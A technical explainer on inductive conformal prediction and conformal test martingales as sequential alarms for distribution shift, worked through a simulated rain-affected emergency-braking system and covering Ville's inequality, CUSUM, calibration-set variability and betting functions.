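# Inductive conformal prediction and conformal martingales for sequential out-of-distribution alarms

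## What a sequential alarm has to promise

A machine-learning model tends to work well on inputs that resemble its training data and often fails on inputs that do not. Inductive conformal prediction and conformal martingales are statistical methods for detecting such unfamiliar inputs while the model is running. The first gives each new input a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual it is compared with a set of ordinary examples. The second combines those numbers over time into a running measure of evidence and raises an alarm when that measure passes a fixed level. The methods date from 2002 and 2003. Their main attraction is that they limit false alarms without requiring a description of what ordinary inputs look like.

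### An emergency brake in the rain

In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) simulate a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h towards a stationary car about 100 metres ahead. A camera delivers 20 frames a second, a neural network estimates the distance to the obstacle from each frame, and a learned controller brakes so that the car stops one to three metres short. The simulator has a rain setting that runs from 0 to 100. They trained the distance network on 8,160 images with the setting between 0 and 20, and its average error on new images from that range was 0.56 metres. In one run with the rain setting in that range, the car stopped after 140 frames, or seven seconds, 1.98 metres from the obstacle.

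In another run, the rain setting passed 20 at the fortieth frame and kept rising. The rain changed only the picture, not how the car handled, but the network's error still grew to almost 11 metres and the car drove into the car in front.

Images with a rain setting up to 20 are in-distribution here, meaning that they come from the same probability distribution as the training images. Images with heavier rain are out-of-distribution. The change point is when a stream passes from one to the other. In the notation of *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026), the observations $X_1, \dots, X_T$ come from a distribution $P_0$ and those from $X_{T+1}$ onwards come from another distribution $P_1$. Nobody knows $T$ in advance, and $T = \infty$ means that no change happens. The alarm sounds at a time $\tau$ that may depend only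 on the observations so far (a "stopping time"), and the detection delay is $\tau - T$. At 90 km/h, a car travels 25 metres during a delay of 20 frames.

Real shifts are seldom this abrupt. In the simulator, the rain built up over 60 to 100 frames, so Cai and Koutsoukos adopted the convention of measuring the delay from the frame at which the rain setting passed 20.

It would be simpler to monitor the network's error directly, but that requires the true distance, which is available in the simulator but not on the road. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the same difficulty for deployed models generally: after a hospital replaces a scanner or a camera lens degrades, the correct answers ("labels") usually arrive late or never, and a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. Monitoring the inputs gives an earlier warning, though the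 model does not always get unusual inputs wrong.

### Exchangeability

Testing for a shift requires an exact definition of "no shift". The most familiar definition is that the observations are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Conformal methods make a slightly weaker assumption called exchangeability, which means that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution.

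IID observations are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations are not always IID. Suppose one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and we pick one at random and toss it repeatedly. The tosses are exchangeable because any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable. But they are not independent, because heads on the first toss makes it more likely that we picked the 90% coin, which raises the probability of heads on the second toss from 0.5 to 0.82.

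By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone first picked a distribution at random and then drew IID observations from it. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) uses this to show that, under a weak technical condition, a betting game is fair under every exchangeable distribution exactly when it is fair under every IID one. The choice between the two assumptions therefore hardly matters when monitoring an endless stream.

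A change point breaks exchangeability because the heavy-rain frames all come at the end. Ordinary video also breaks it, even in fine weather, because neighbouring frames look alike, which makes a shuffled film easy to tell from the original. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged that their camera inputs are correlated in time, so any guarantee that rests on exchangeability is in doubt for raw footage.

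### The gambler's wealth

Suppose the frames are independent and a monitor tests each one separately with a 1% chance of a false alarm. Over a braking manoeuvre of 140 frames, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{140}$, about 76%. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Anscombe called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954. A monitor that checks the evidence after every observation therefore needs a measure of evidence that stays valid under repeated checking.

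Betting supplies one. A gambler starts with wealth $M_0 = 1$ and bets against the null hypothesis, which here is the claim that no shift has occurred. Before each observation $X_t$ the gambler chooses a payoff $S_t$ that is never negative and whose expected value under the null hypothesis, given the past, is exactly 1. The whole of the current wealth goes into the bet:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \cdot S_t(X_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}[M_t \mid \text{past}] = M_{t-1}.$$

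A test martingale is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has no expected gain or loss while the null hypothesis holds. If the bets may also be unfavourable to the gambler, so that the expected payoff is at most 1, the process is a test supermartingale, and the false-alarm bound below still applies.

Suppose one fine-weather frame in ten counts as strange, independently of the others. A bet that multiplies a gambler's wealth by 5.5 on a strange frame and by 0.5 on an ordinary one is fair, since $0.1 \times 5.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 1$. If rain makes half the frames strange, each pair of one strange and one ordinary frame multiplies the wealth by 2.75, so it grows quickly. In fine weather, a typical run of ten frames contains one strange frame and nine ordinary ones, and leaves the gambler with about a hundredth of the starting wealth. The average over all possible runs still equals the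 starting wealth exactly, because a few lucky runs make up for the many poor ones.

Ville's inequality limits how common those lucky runs can be. Jean Ville published it in 1939 as the theorem of gamblers' ruin: a gambler who starts with one unit and plays on until the casino's whole capital is won has little chance of succeeding. For a test martingale and any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$\mathbb{P}(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

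The proof is short. Let $\nu$ be the first time at which the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, and let the gambler stop betting at time $\nu$ or after $N$ rounds, whichever comes first. Stopping early cannot turn a fair game into a favourable one, so the expected final wealth is still 1. (This is the optional stopping theorem, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) credits to Doob.) The final wealth is never negative, and it is at least $1/\alpha$ whenever $\nu \le N$. Therefore

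$$1 = \mathbb{E}[M_{\min(\nu, N)}] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{P}(\nu \le N),$$

which gives $\mathbb{P}(\nu \le N) \le \alpha$ for every $N$. Letting $N$ grow without limit completes the argument.

The bound depends on the condition that wealth never goes negative. A gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss and be certain to come out ahead eventually, so no such bound would apply.

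So an alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding on a stream with no shift, however long the stream runs and however often anyone checks the wealth. The true chance is usually a little lower, because wealth moves in jumps and tends to overshoot the threshold. Ramdas and colleagues regard this difference as minor in practice.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

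Ville's inequality controls the probability of false alarm, the chance that an alarm ever sounds on an endless stream with no shift. Writing $\mathbb{P}_\infty$ and $\mathbb{E}_\infty$ for probability and expectation when no change ever comes, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty) \le \alpha.$$

Most of the literature on change detection uses a different criterion, the average run length, which is the expected number of observations until the first false alarm. The requirement is $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] \ge \gamma$ for some large $\gamma$. At 20 frames a second, one hour of driving is 72,000 frames, so a designer who can accept a false alarm about once an hour would set $\gamma = 72{,}000$. The test with a 1% error rate on each frame has an average run length of 100 frames, or five seconds.

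No detector can have both a probability of false alarm below one and a finite average run length. If the probability is below one, there is a positive probability that the alarm never sounds and $\tau$ is infinite, which makes the mean of $\tau$ infinite. A detector with a finite average run length will therefore raise a false alarm eventually with probability one. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, illustrates this with independent tests that each signal with probability $1/\gamma$. The mean waiting time is $\gamma$, and the alarm sounds eventually with probability one.

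A detector that keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below one has an infinite average run length, so it meets the requirement $\mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] \ge \gamma$ for every $\gamma$. However, an infinite average run length does not guarantee a false alarm probability below one. If the chance of still having no alarm after $n$ observations is $1/(n+1)$, the mean waiting time is infinite, but the alarm is certain to sound eventually.

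Average run length also has a weakness, because it constrains only a mean, as Ramdas (2026) stresses in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. A detector that sounds at the first frame with probability one half and otherwise waits until frame $2\gamma$ has an average run length above $\gamma$, yet half of all drives begin with a false alarm. Ramdas showed that e-detectors, a class of detectors built from betting processes, avoid this because they satisfy $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le t) \le t/\gamma$ at every fixed time $t$. With $\gamma = 72{,}000$, the chance of a false alarm in the first 140 frames is then at most 0.2%. Song lists a further criterion, a bound on the probability of a false alarm before some fixed horizon. This may well be the most natural criterion for a brake that operates for seven seconds at a time.

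The choice of criterion depends on what an alarm triggers. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend using the probability of false alarm when a false alarm would have unacceptable consequences, and average run length when an occasional one is tolerable. Withdrawing a model from service or retraining it from scratch falls under the first case. If the alarm instead hands control briefly to a backup and the monitor then restarts, the relevant measure is the frequency of interruptions, which is one divided by the average run length.

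The stricter guarantee delays detection. Vovk calls it "strong validity" and concedes that it is sometimes too strong. During a long quiet period the gambler's wealth shrinks, as it did in the ten-frame example, and after a late change the gambler has to recover that loss before the alarm can sound.

For detectors with no prior knowledge of what normal looks like, results bound the delay with high probability rather than on average, because the expected delay can be infinite. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) gives the example of a stream that follows the post-change distribution from its first observation. Such a stream contains no change, so with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ the alarm never sounds.

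Older Bayesian work, which treats the change point as random, uses "probability of false alarm" differently, to mean the chance that the alarm comes before the change.

### What the classical detectors need to know

Change detection was a mature subject long before conformal prediction. Walter Shewhart's control charts of 1931 compared each new measurement with a fixed limit and ignored the earlier ones. E. S. Page's cumulative sum procedure of 1954, CUSUM for short, added memory. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out how it works. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be the probability densities of an observation before and after the change, and let

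$$\ell(x) = \log \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

This log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. CUSUM adds it up and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)), \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $b$. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, sums the evidence over all possible change points, while CUSUM uses only the one with the strongest evidence. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is $R_n = (1 + R_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(X_n)}$, with $R_0 = 0$.

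Xie and colleagues applied CUSUM to standard normal data whose mean shifted from 0 to 0.1 after 500 observations, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have given a quicker alarm, but also a false one at observation 112.

When both densities are known, a slightly modified CUSUM has the smallest possible worst-case average delay among all procedures with a given average run length $\gamma$. For large $\gamma$, that delay is roughly $\log \gamma / D$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f_1$ from $f_0$, a measure of how easy the two are to tell apart. If the mean of a normal distribution shifts by one standard deviation, $D = 0.5$, and an average run length of 72,000 frames gives a delay of about 22 frames.

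These classical detectors amount to betting with exact knowledge of both distributions. The bet is the ratio $f_1(X)/f_0(X)$, which is fair because its expected value under $f_0$ is 1. Ramdas and colleagues point out that when $f_1$ is true, no other bet makes the logarithm of wealth grow faster on average.

For the emergency brake, nobody knows either density. There is no formula for $f_0$, the density of camera images in light rain. The density after the change, $f_1$, is even harder to specify, because the change might be a downpour, a dirty lens or, as in another of Cai and Koutsoukos's experiments, black lines that an attacker has painted on the road. Statisticians have relaxed the requirement on $f_1$ by letting it range over a parametric family and then taking the best-fitting member or a weighted average. These methods still require $f_0$, and an error there is more damaging, because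 a bet that is fair under the wrong $f_0$ may be favourable under the right one, in which case wealth grows without any shift.

Conformal methods let the gambler bet without knowing the distribution $f_0$, because the bets are on ranks. If the observations are exchangeable, the rank of a new observation among the earlier ones is equally likely to take any value, whatever $f_0$ is, so the gambler knows the odds.

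## From calibration scores to p-values, 2002 to 2015

Camera frames have no natural order, so a monitor needs a score to rank them by. Conformal methods use a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when an observation looks stranger relative to the training data. The rank of a new observation's score among the scores of ordinary observations gives its p-value.

### Why the original method was too slow

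The original method grew out of work by Gammerman, Vapnik and Vovk in 1998 on attaching a level of confidence to each prediction of a learning algorithm. Given $n$ old observations and a new one, it scores each of the $n+1$ against the other $n$. This equal treatment makes the ranks fair, but each new observation changes every score. If the score comes from a trained model, the method has to retrain the model for each new observation, and in classification it has to do so once for every label the observation might have.

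Papadopoulos (2008), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction*, estimated how long the original conformal method would take with neural networks. One data set described conditions aboard a space shuttle, with 43,500 training examples, 14,500 test examples and seven possible labels. An ordinary network took 16,569 seconds on it, or about 4.6 hours. The original conformal method would need $7 \times 14{,}500 = 101{,}500$ such runs, or about 53 years.

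In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues proposed training the model only once and holding out some data for the ranking. On the shuttle data this inductive version took 11,418 seconds, less than the ordinary network, because it trained on fewer examples. Even with the smaller training set, the error rate did not change on the shuttle data and rose only from 10.24% to 10.40% on a set of satellite images.

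### Splitting the data

The inductive method divides the available data in two. The proper training set serves to fit the scoring function. The calibration set, which plays no part in the fitting, supplies the scores against which new ones are to be ranked. The steps are:

1. Set aside $n$ in-distribution observations as the calibration set. The rest form the proper training set.
2. Fit the scoring function $s$ to the proper training set and freeze it.
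3. Compute the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and sort them.
4. When a new observation $X$ arrives, compute its score $s(X)$.
5. Count the calibration scores that are at least as large as $s(X)$, and convert the count into the conformal p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(X)\}}{n+1}.$$

A small p-value means that few calibration observations were at least as strange as the new one. Only the last two steps happen while the model is running, and the counting takes little compute. A binary search finds the position of a new score in a sorted list of 10,000 in about 14 comparisons.

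The training and calibration sets must not overlap. If the score is the distance to the nearest training observation and the calibration data is the training data itself, every calibration score is zero, because each observation is at distance zero from itself. Practically every new frame then gets the smallest possible p-value, whether or not it shows rain. Learned scores have a milder version of the same problem, since a model usually fits its own training data better than fresh data.

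Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to make predictions rather than raise alarms, so they computed a p-value for each candidate label of a new example and kept the labels whose p-values exceeded a chosen level. A monitor of unlabelled inputs needs only one p-value per input. Papadopoulos hinted at this use by reporting the largest p-value over all labels as the "credibility" of a prediction and observing that a very low value can mean that the new example is not representative of the training set.

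### Choosing a score

A common nonconformity score is the average distance from an observation to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the proper training set. It has few parameters and requires no training. *Conformal k-NN Anomaly Detector for Univariate Data Streams* (2017) points out that such a distance has no natural scale. Whether a distance of 3.8 is large depends on the data, and can be judged by ranking it among the calibration scores.

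Plain distance can still miss anomalies when normal data are denser in some places than in others. Laxhammar and Falkman, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories* (2012), considered ship movements, where normal tracks run close together in harbours and far apart in open water. A ship that strays from its lane in a harbour may be closer to its neighbours than a normal ship at sea. They therefore used a score that compares the density of tracks around an observation with the density around its neighbours. A more basic difficulty with camera images is that the monitor would have to store and search the whole training set.

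An autoencoder avoids that. It is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. After training on fine-weather images, it tends to rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the squared difference between input and reconstruction can serve as the score. Cai and Koutsoukos used a variant of the autoencoder for their braking car.

If the model under watch is a classifier, its own output offers a third score. A classifier typically produces a probability $q_j$ for each label $j$, and the entropy

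$$H = -\sum_j q_j \log q_j$$

measures how undecided it is. With three labels and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities give 1.10. Papadopoulos had used a related score, the largest output among the wrong labels minus the output for the right one, but that requires the right label. Entropy does not. Its weakness is that a network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, and such an input gets a low score.

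A bad score lowers the chance of detecting a shift but does not cause extra false alarms. Papadopoulos gives the extreme case of a score that equals 1 for every observation. All the p-values are then 1, so they are valid but cannot reveal a shift.

### The rank argument

Suppose the calibration set has 19 scores, here in order:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7, 5.9.

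A new score of 2.4 has nine calibration scores above it, so $p = 10/20 = 0.5$. A new score of 3.8 has three above it, so $p = 4/20 = 0.2$. New scores of 6.4 and 640 both exceed every calibration score, so both get $p = 1/20 = 0.05$.

The basic guarantee is that, if the calibration observations and the new one are exchangeable, then for every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1

$$\mathbb{P}(p \le \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon.$$

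In their proof, Papadopoulos and colleagues treat the proper training set as fixed and the other $n+1$ observations as generated in two stages. First an unordered collection is drawn, and then its members are put in order, with all $(n+1)!$ orderings equally likely. The new observation is the last in the order, so it is equally likely to be any member of the collection.

Let $k$ be the largest whole number not exceeding $\varepsilon(n+1)$. The numerator of the p-value counts the scores in the collection that are at least as large as the new one, including the new one itself, so $p \le \varepsilon$ exactly when this count is at most $k$. At most $k$ members of the collection can have a count of $k$ or less, because the count for the lowest-scoring of these members includes all of them. The chance that the new observation is one of these members is at most $k/(n+1)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$.

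The proper training set need not resemble the calibration set for the p-values to be valid. A scoring function fitted to old or simulated data still gives valid p-values, though they may not be useful. An alarm therefore compares the stream with the calibration data, so if those data were collected in drizzle, drizzle counts as ordinary, whatever the weather in the training data.

When no two scores are equal, the p-value is equally likely to be any of $1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), \dots, 1$. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$, so 19 calibration scores can never give $p \le 0.01$, and at least 99 are needed. For this reason, Papadopoulos used calibration sets of 199 and 999, one less than a multiple of 100. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) describe how to avoid this limit by replacing the ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution.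 This method can produce arbitrarily small p-values, but the finite-sample guarantee no longer applies.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new observation itself. Some versions, including the one printed by Cai and Koutsoukos, leave it out and use the fraction of calibration scores that are at least as large as the new score. In the example, a score of 6.4 then gets a p-value of $0/19 = 0$. An ordinary observation scores higher than all 19 calibration scores with probability $1/20$, so it gets a p-value of zero 5% of the time, whereas a valid p-value would be zero with probability zero. With thousands of calibration scores, the two versions hardly differ for most purposes. But a gambler whose payoff grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero would have infinite wealth after the first zero, and no amount of later evidence could reduce it.

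Ties need some care as well. If the new score in the example is 4.0, it equals one of the calibration scores, and the formula gives $p = 4/20$, the more cautious of the two possible ranks. The randomised version breaks ties by lot, with a number $U$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i > s(X)\} + U\,(1 + \#\{i : s_i = s(X)\})}{n+1}.$$

For a score of 4.0, this gives a number between 0.1 and 0.2. The randomised p-value is exactly uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. If $g$ of the $n+1$ scores share some value and $a$ scores exceed it, the new score belongs to this group with probability $g/(n+1)$, and its p-value is then uniform between $a/(n+1)$ and $(a+g)/(n+1)$. The groups' intervals cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping, and each has probability equal to its length. Even without ties, randomisation fills the gaps between ranks, so p-values can fall below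 $1/(n+1)$. With the useless constant score, randomisation replaces p-values that all equal 1 with uniform random numbers that don't depend on the data.

### The false-alarm rate of one calibration set

The probability in the guarantee averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the new observation, but someone who deploys a monitor usually keeps using one calibration set. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) consider researchers who each collect their own data. The method works on average across all of them, but a researcher with an "unlucky" calibration set may get too many false alarms indefinitely. The averaged guarantee is called marginal, while one that holds for the calibration set in hand is called calibration-conditional.

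If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, we can calculate exactly how the false-alarm probability varies with the calibration set drawn. Take the p-value without randomisation and let $\varepsilon = k/(n+1)$ for a whole number $k$. Then $p \le \varepsilon$ exactly when the new score exceeds the $k$-th largest calibration score. This threshold is fixed after calibration, so each later ordinary observation exceeds it with the same probability $Q$, which is the false-alarm probability for this calibration set.

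To find the distribution of $Q$, replace each calibration score $s_i$ by $u_i$, the probability that a fresh ordinary observation scores higher than $s_i$. The numbers $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores, and $Q$ is the $k$-th smallest of them. For $Q$ to fall close to $q$, one of the $u_i$ must fall close to $q$, with $k-1$ of the others below it and $n-k$ above. Counting the ways in which this can happen gives the density

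$$f(q) = \frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\; q^{k-1}(1-q)^{n-k},$$

which is the Beta$(k, n+1-k)$ distribution. Its mean and variance are

$$\mathbb{E}[Q] = \frac{k}{n+1} = \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(Q) = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n+2}.$$

The mean recovers the marginal guarantee. For $n = 99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $k = 5$ and the variance is $0.0475/101$. The standard deviation is about 0.022, so a false-alarm rate of 3% or 7% would not be unusual.

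Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, expressed the same law through the binomial distribution, which makes it easy to calculate the risk of a bad calibration set. $Q$ exceeds $q$ exactly when at most $k-1$ of the $n$ uniform numbers fall at or below $q$. In the example, the chance that the true rate is more than double the nominal 5% is the chance of at most four successes in 99 trials with success probability 0.1, which is about 2.5%. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, give a worse case, with only 30 calibration scores and a nominal rate of 10%. About 15% of such calibration sets produce a true rate above 15%, and about 4% produce a rate above 20%. If ties can occur, the Beta law is still a conservative bound, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024).

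Papadopoulos's shuttle experiment may show the effect in real data. With 999 calibration examples and a nominal error rate of 5%, the prediction sets missed the true label for 6.48% of the 14,500 test examples. Random variation in the test examples gives this error rate a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points, but variation in the calibration set contributes another 0.7. Together, they put the result roughly two standard deviations above 5%. Chance could plausibly produce a gap this large, though a slight difference between the training and test data could also explain it.

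A larger calibration set reduces the spread slowly. Bringing the standard deviation at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ down to 0.005 takes about 1,900 scores. The alternative is to use a stricter threshold. With 99 scores and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the monitor flags only observations stranger than every example in the calibration set, and the true false-alarm rate stays below 5% for more than 99% of calibration sets. However, the stricter threshold also makes the monitor miss more shifts.

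### Flagging observations one at a time

Laxhammar and Falkman turned these p-values into a detector. Their 2012 paper on ship tracks used an earlier version, the conformal anomaly detector, which recomputed all the scores each time a new observation arrived. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2015) replaced it with the inductive conformal anomaly detector, which computes a p-value for each observation and flags the observation if $p < \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated false-alarm rate. The user has to choose only $\varepsilon$ and the score.

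With 99 calibration scores and no randomisation, $p$ is never below 0.01, so a detector with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ would never flag anything, because the inequality is strict. Laxhammar and Falkman used the randomised p-value in the earlier detector, which avoids the problem.

They describe the false-alarm rate as "well-calibrated", meaning that the fraction of ordinary observations flagged in error should be close to $\varepsilon$ over time. This holds if the data are IID and each observation is added to the calibration set after it is ranked. If the calibration set stays fixed, the long-run fraction settles at $Q$ instead. Tests on real ship tracks confirmed the alarm rate, but the tracks had no labels, so the tests could not measure how many abnormal ships the detector caught.

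Growing the calibration set also requires choosing which observations to add. Adding all of them lets anomalies in, but leaving out the flagged ones excludes the strangest ordinary observations, which makes the next strange but ordinary observation more likely to be flagged. Laxhammar and Falkman suggested having a human check the flagged observations and adding everything except confirmed anomalies.

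This design suits a coastguard officer who can look into one ship in a hundred, but it is no use as an alarm for the emergency brake. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it again has a 1% error rate on each frame, which at 20 frames a second means a false alarm about every five seconds. A poor calibration set makes the rate higher still. With 99 calibration scores and the rule $p \le 0.01$, about one set in twenty has a true false-alarm rate above 3%, or at least one false alarm every 1.7 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos rejected single p-values for this reason.

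Lowering $\varepsilon$ does not fix the method. One false alarm an hour would require $\varepsilon = 1/72{,}000$, and without randomisation a p-value can be that small only if the calibration set has at least 71,999 frames. With 71,999 frames, the detector would react only to a frame stranger than all of them.

Statisticians who run many tests often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to do this, controls the rate for conformal p-values on average over calibration sets, even though p-values that share a calibration set depend on one another. The procedure picks out individual observations from a batch, which suits a bank deciding which transactions to investigate, but the brake depends on whether the whole stream has changed.

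Testing each frame separately also ignores evidence that accumulates across frames. Suppose steady drizzle pushes every p-value into the range from 0.02 to 0.3. A detector with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ raises no alarm during the entire drive. Yet if the p-values were independent and uniform, as they should be in fine weather, the chance that ten in a row would all fall below 0.3 is $0.3^{10}$, about six in a million.

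## Betting against uniform p-values, 2003 to 2012

Ten p-values in a row below 0.3 are strong evidence of a shift only if the p-values of ordinary observations are independent. Independence seems doubtful when each observation joins the calibration set after being ranked, because its score then affects all later ranks. For example, one unusually high score early in the stream slightly raises every later p-value.

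The p-values are still independent, a result that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* credits to Vovk in 2002. In 2003, Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the conformal test martingale, a test martingale built by betting on conformal p-values. *Conformal e-prediction* (2020) traces it to the independence result.

### Why the ranks are independent

Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the scores in order of arrival. The randomised p-value of the $n$-th observation ranks it among all the observations so far, including itself:

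$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i > s_n\} + U_n\,\#\{i \le n : s_i = s_n\}}{n}.$$

The $U_n$ are random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of each other and of the data. If the observations are exchangeable, then $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) restates this theorem from the 2003 work.

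Three observations with low, middle and high scores are enough to show why. Exchangeability makes the six possible orders of arrival equally likely. In the table, rank 1 is the highest score so far.

| Order of arrival | Rank of the second among two | Rank of the third among three |
|---|---|---|
| low, middle, high | 1 | 1 |
| middle, low, high | 2 | 1 |
| low, high, middle | 1 | 2 |
| high, low, middle | 2 | 2 |
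| middle, high, low | 1 | 3 |
| high, middle, low | 2 | 3 |

Each pair of ranks occurs exactly once, so learning that the third observation has the highest score doesn't make the second observation's rank any less uncertain.

The general proof works backwards in time. Fix $n$, and suppose we know the first $n$ observations as an unordered collection and all the later observations in order. Every ordering of the first $n$ is still equally likely, so the $n$-th observation is equally likely to hold any of the $n$ ranks. But this information determines every later rank, because a later observation's rank depends on which scores came before it and not on their order. The rank of the $n$-th observation is therefore uniform whatever the later ranks are. Since this holds for every $n$, the ranks are independent. The random number $U_n$ then spreads each rank evenly over an interval of length $1/n$,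 which makes $p_n$ uniform, and handles ties as before.

The first p-value is pure noise, since the first observation has nothing to rank against and $p_1 = U_1$.

### A frozen score and a growing calibration set

The early martingales rescored every past observation whenever a new one arrived, which made them as slow as the original conformal method. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) fitted the scoring function once, to a separate training set, and kept it fixed. The proof still works because an observation's score no longer depends on the other observations in the stream, so it cannot depend on their order.

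A monitor of this kind computes a randomised p-value for each new observation as before, then inserts the new score into the sorted list of calibration scores. With 1,000 calibration scores, the first live observation ranks among 1,001 scores and the second among 1,002. The proof that the p-values are independent relies on this growing calibration set and fails for a fixed one. However, after a shift, scores from unfamiliar observations also enter the list and make later observations look ordinary.

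Freezing the score seems to weaken detection very little. Volkhonskiy and colleagues simulated normal data with a change in the mean and used the distance from the average as the score. They found almost no difference between the inductive version and the original in the trade-off between delay and false alarms.

### Betting functions

A betting function $g$ assigns a nonnegative payoff to each possible p-value, with an average payoff of 1 when the p-value is uniform:

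$$g(p) \ge 0, \qquad \int_0^1 g(p)\,dp = 1.$$

A simple example from Volkhonskiy and colleagues pays 1.5 if $p$ is below 0.5 and 0.5 otherwise. The gambler chooses a betting function $g_n$ before each observation, possibly in the light of the earlier p-values, and stakes the whole of the current wealth. After $n$ observations the wealth is

$$M_n = g_1(p_1)\,g_2(p_2)\cdots g_n(p_n), \qquad M_0 = 1.$$

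If the observations are exchangeable, $p_n$ is uniform whatever the earlier p-values were, so

$$\mathbb{E}[M_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}] = M_{n-1}\int_0^1 g_n(p)\,dp = M_{n-1}.$$

The wealth is thus a test martingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Fedorova and colleagues suggest 20 and 100 as convenient thresholds, which limit the probability of a false alarm to 5% and 1%.

The betting function $g_n$ may depend on past p-values but not on past scores. Suppose ordinary scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the first one is 0.9. The second exceeds it with probability only 0.1, so a gambler who had seen the 0.9 could bet against a small second p-value and expect a profit even without a shift. Vovk notes that if bets may depend on the observations themselves, the only wealth process that is fair under every exchangeable distribution is a constant one. Tuning the betting function to the raw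 scores while the monitor is running therefore loses the guarantee.

Randomisation is less critical. The p-value without it is never smaller than the randomised one. If the betting functions are fixed in advance and decrease as $p$ rises, omitting the randomisation cannot increase the wealth, so the bound on false alarms still holds. The bound is not guaranteed without randomisation when betting on large p-values.

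### The power bet

The 2003 martingales used the betting function

$$g(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a setting of the bet and not a false-alarm rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

To see how fast wealth grows after a shift, suppose that the post-shift p-values are independent draws from a density $f$. Each observation adds $\log g(p)$ to the logarithm of the wealth, so over a long run the average gain per observation approaches

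$$\int_0^1 f(p)\log g(p)\,dp.$$

The best betting function is $f$ itself. Since $\log x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$,

$$\int_0^1 f\log\frac{g}{f}\,dp \;\le\; \int_0^1 f\left(\frac{g}{f} - 1\right)dp = \int_0^1 g\,dp - \int_0^1 f\,dp = 0,$$

so no $g$ does better than $g = f$. The growth rate is then $\int f \log f$, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $f$ from the uniform density. Vovk compares this to Kelly gambling, in which a bettor at a horse race divides the stake among the horses in proportion to their chances of winning.

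Without a shift, $f$ is 1 everywhere and the rate is $\int \log g$. By the same inequality, this is negative for every betting function except the constant 1, which means not betting.

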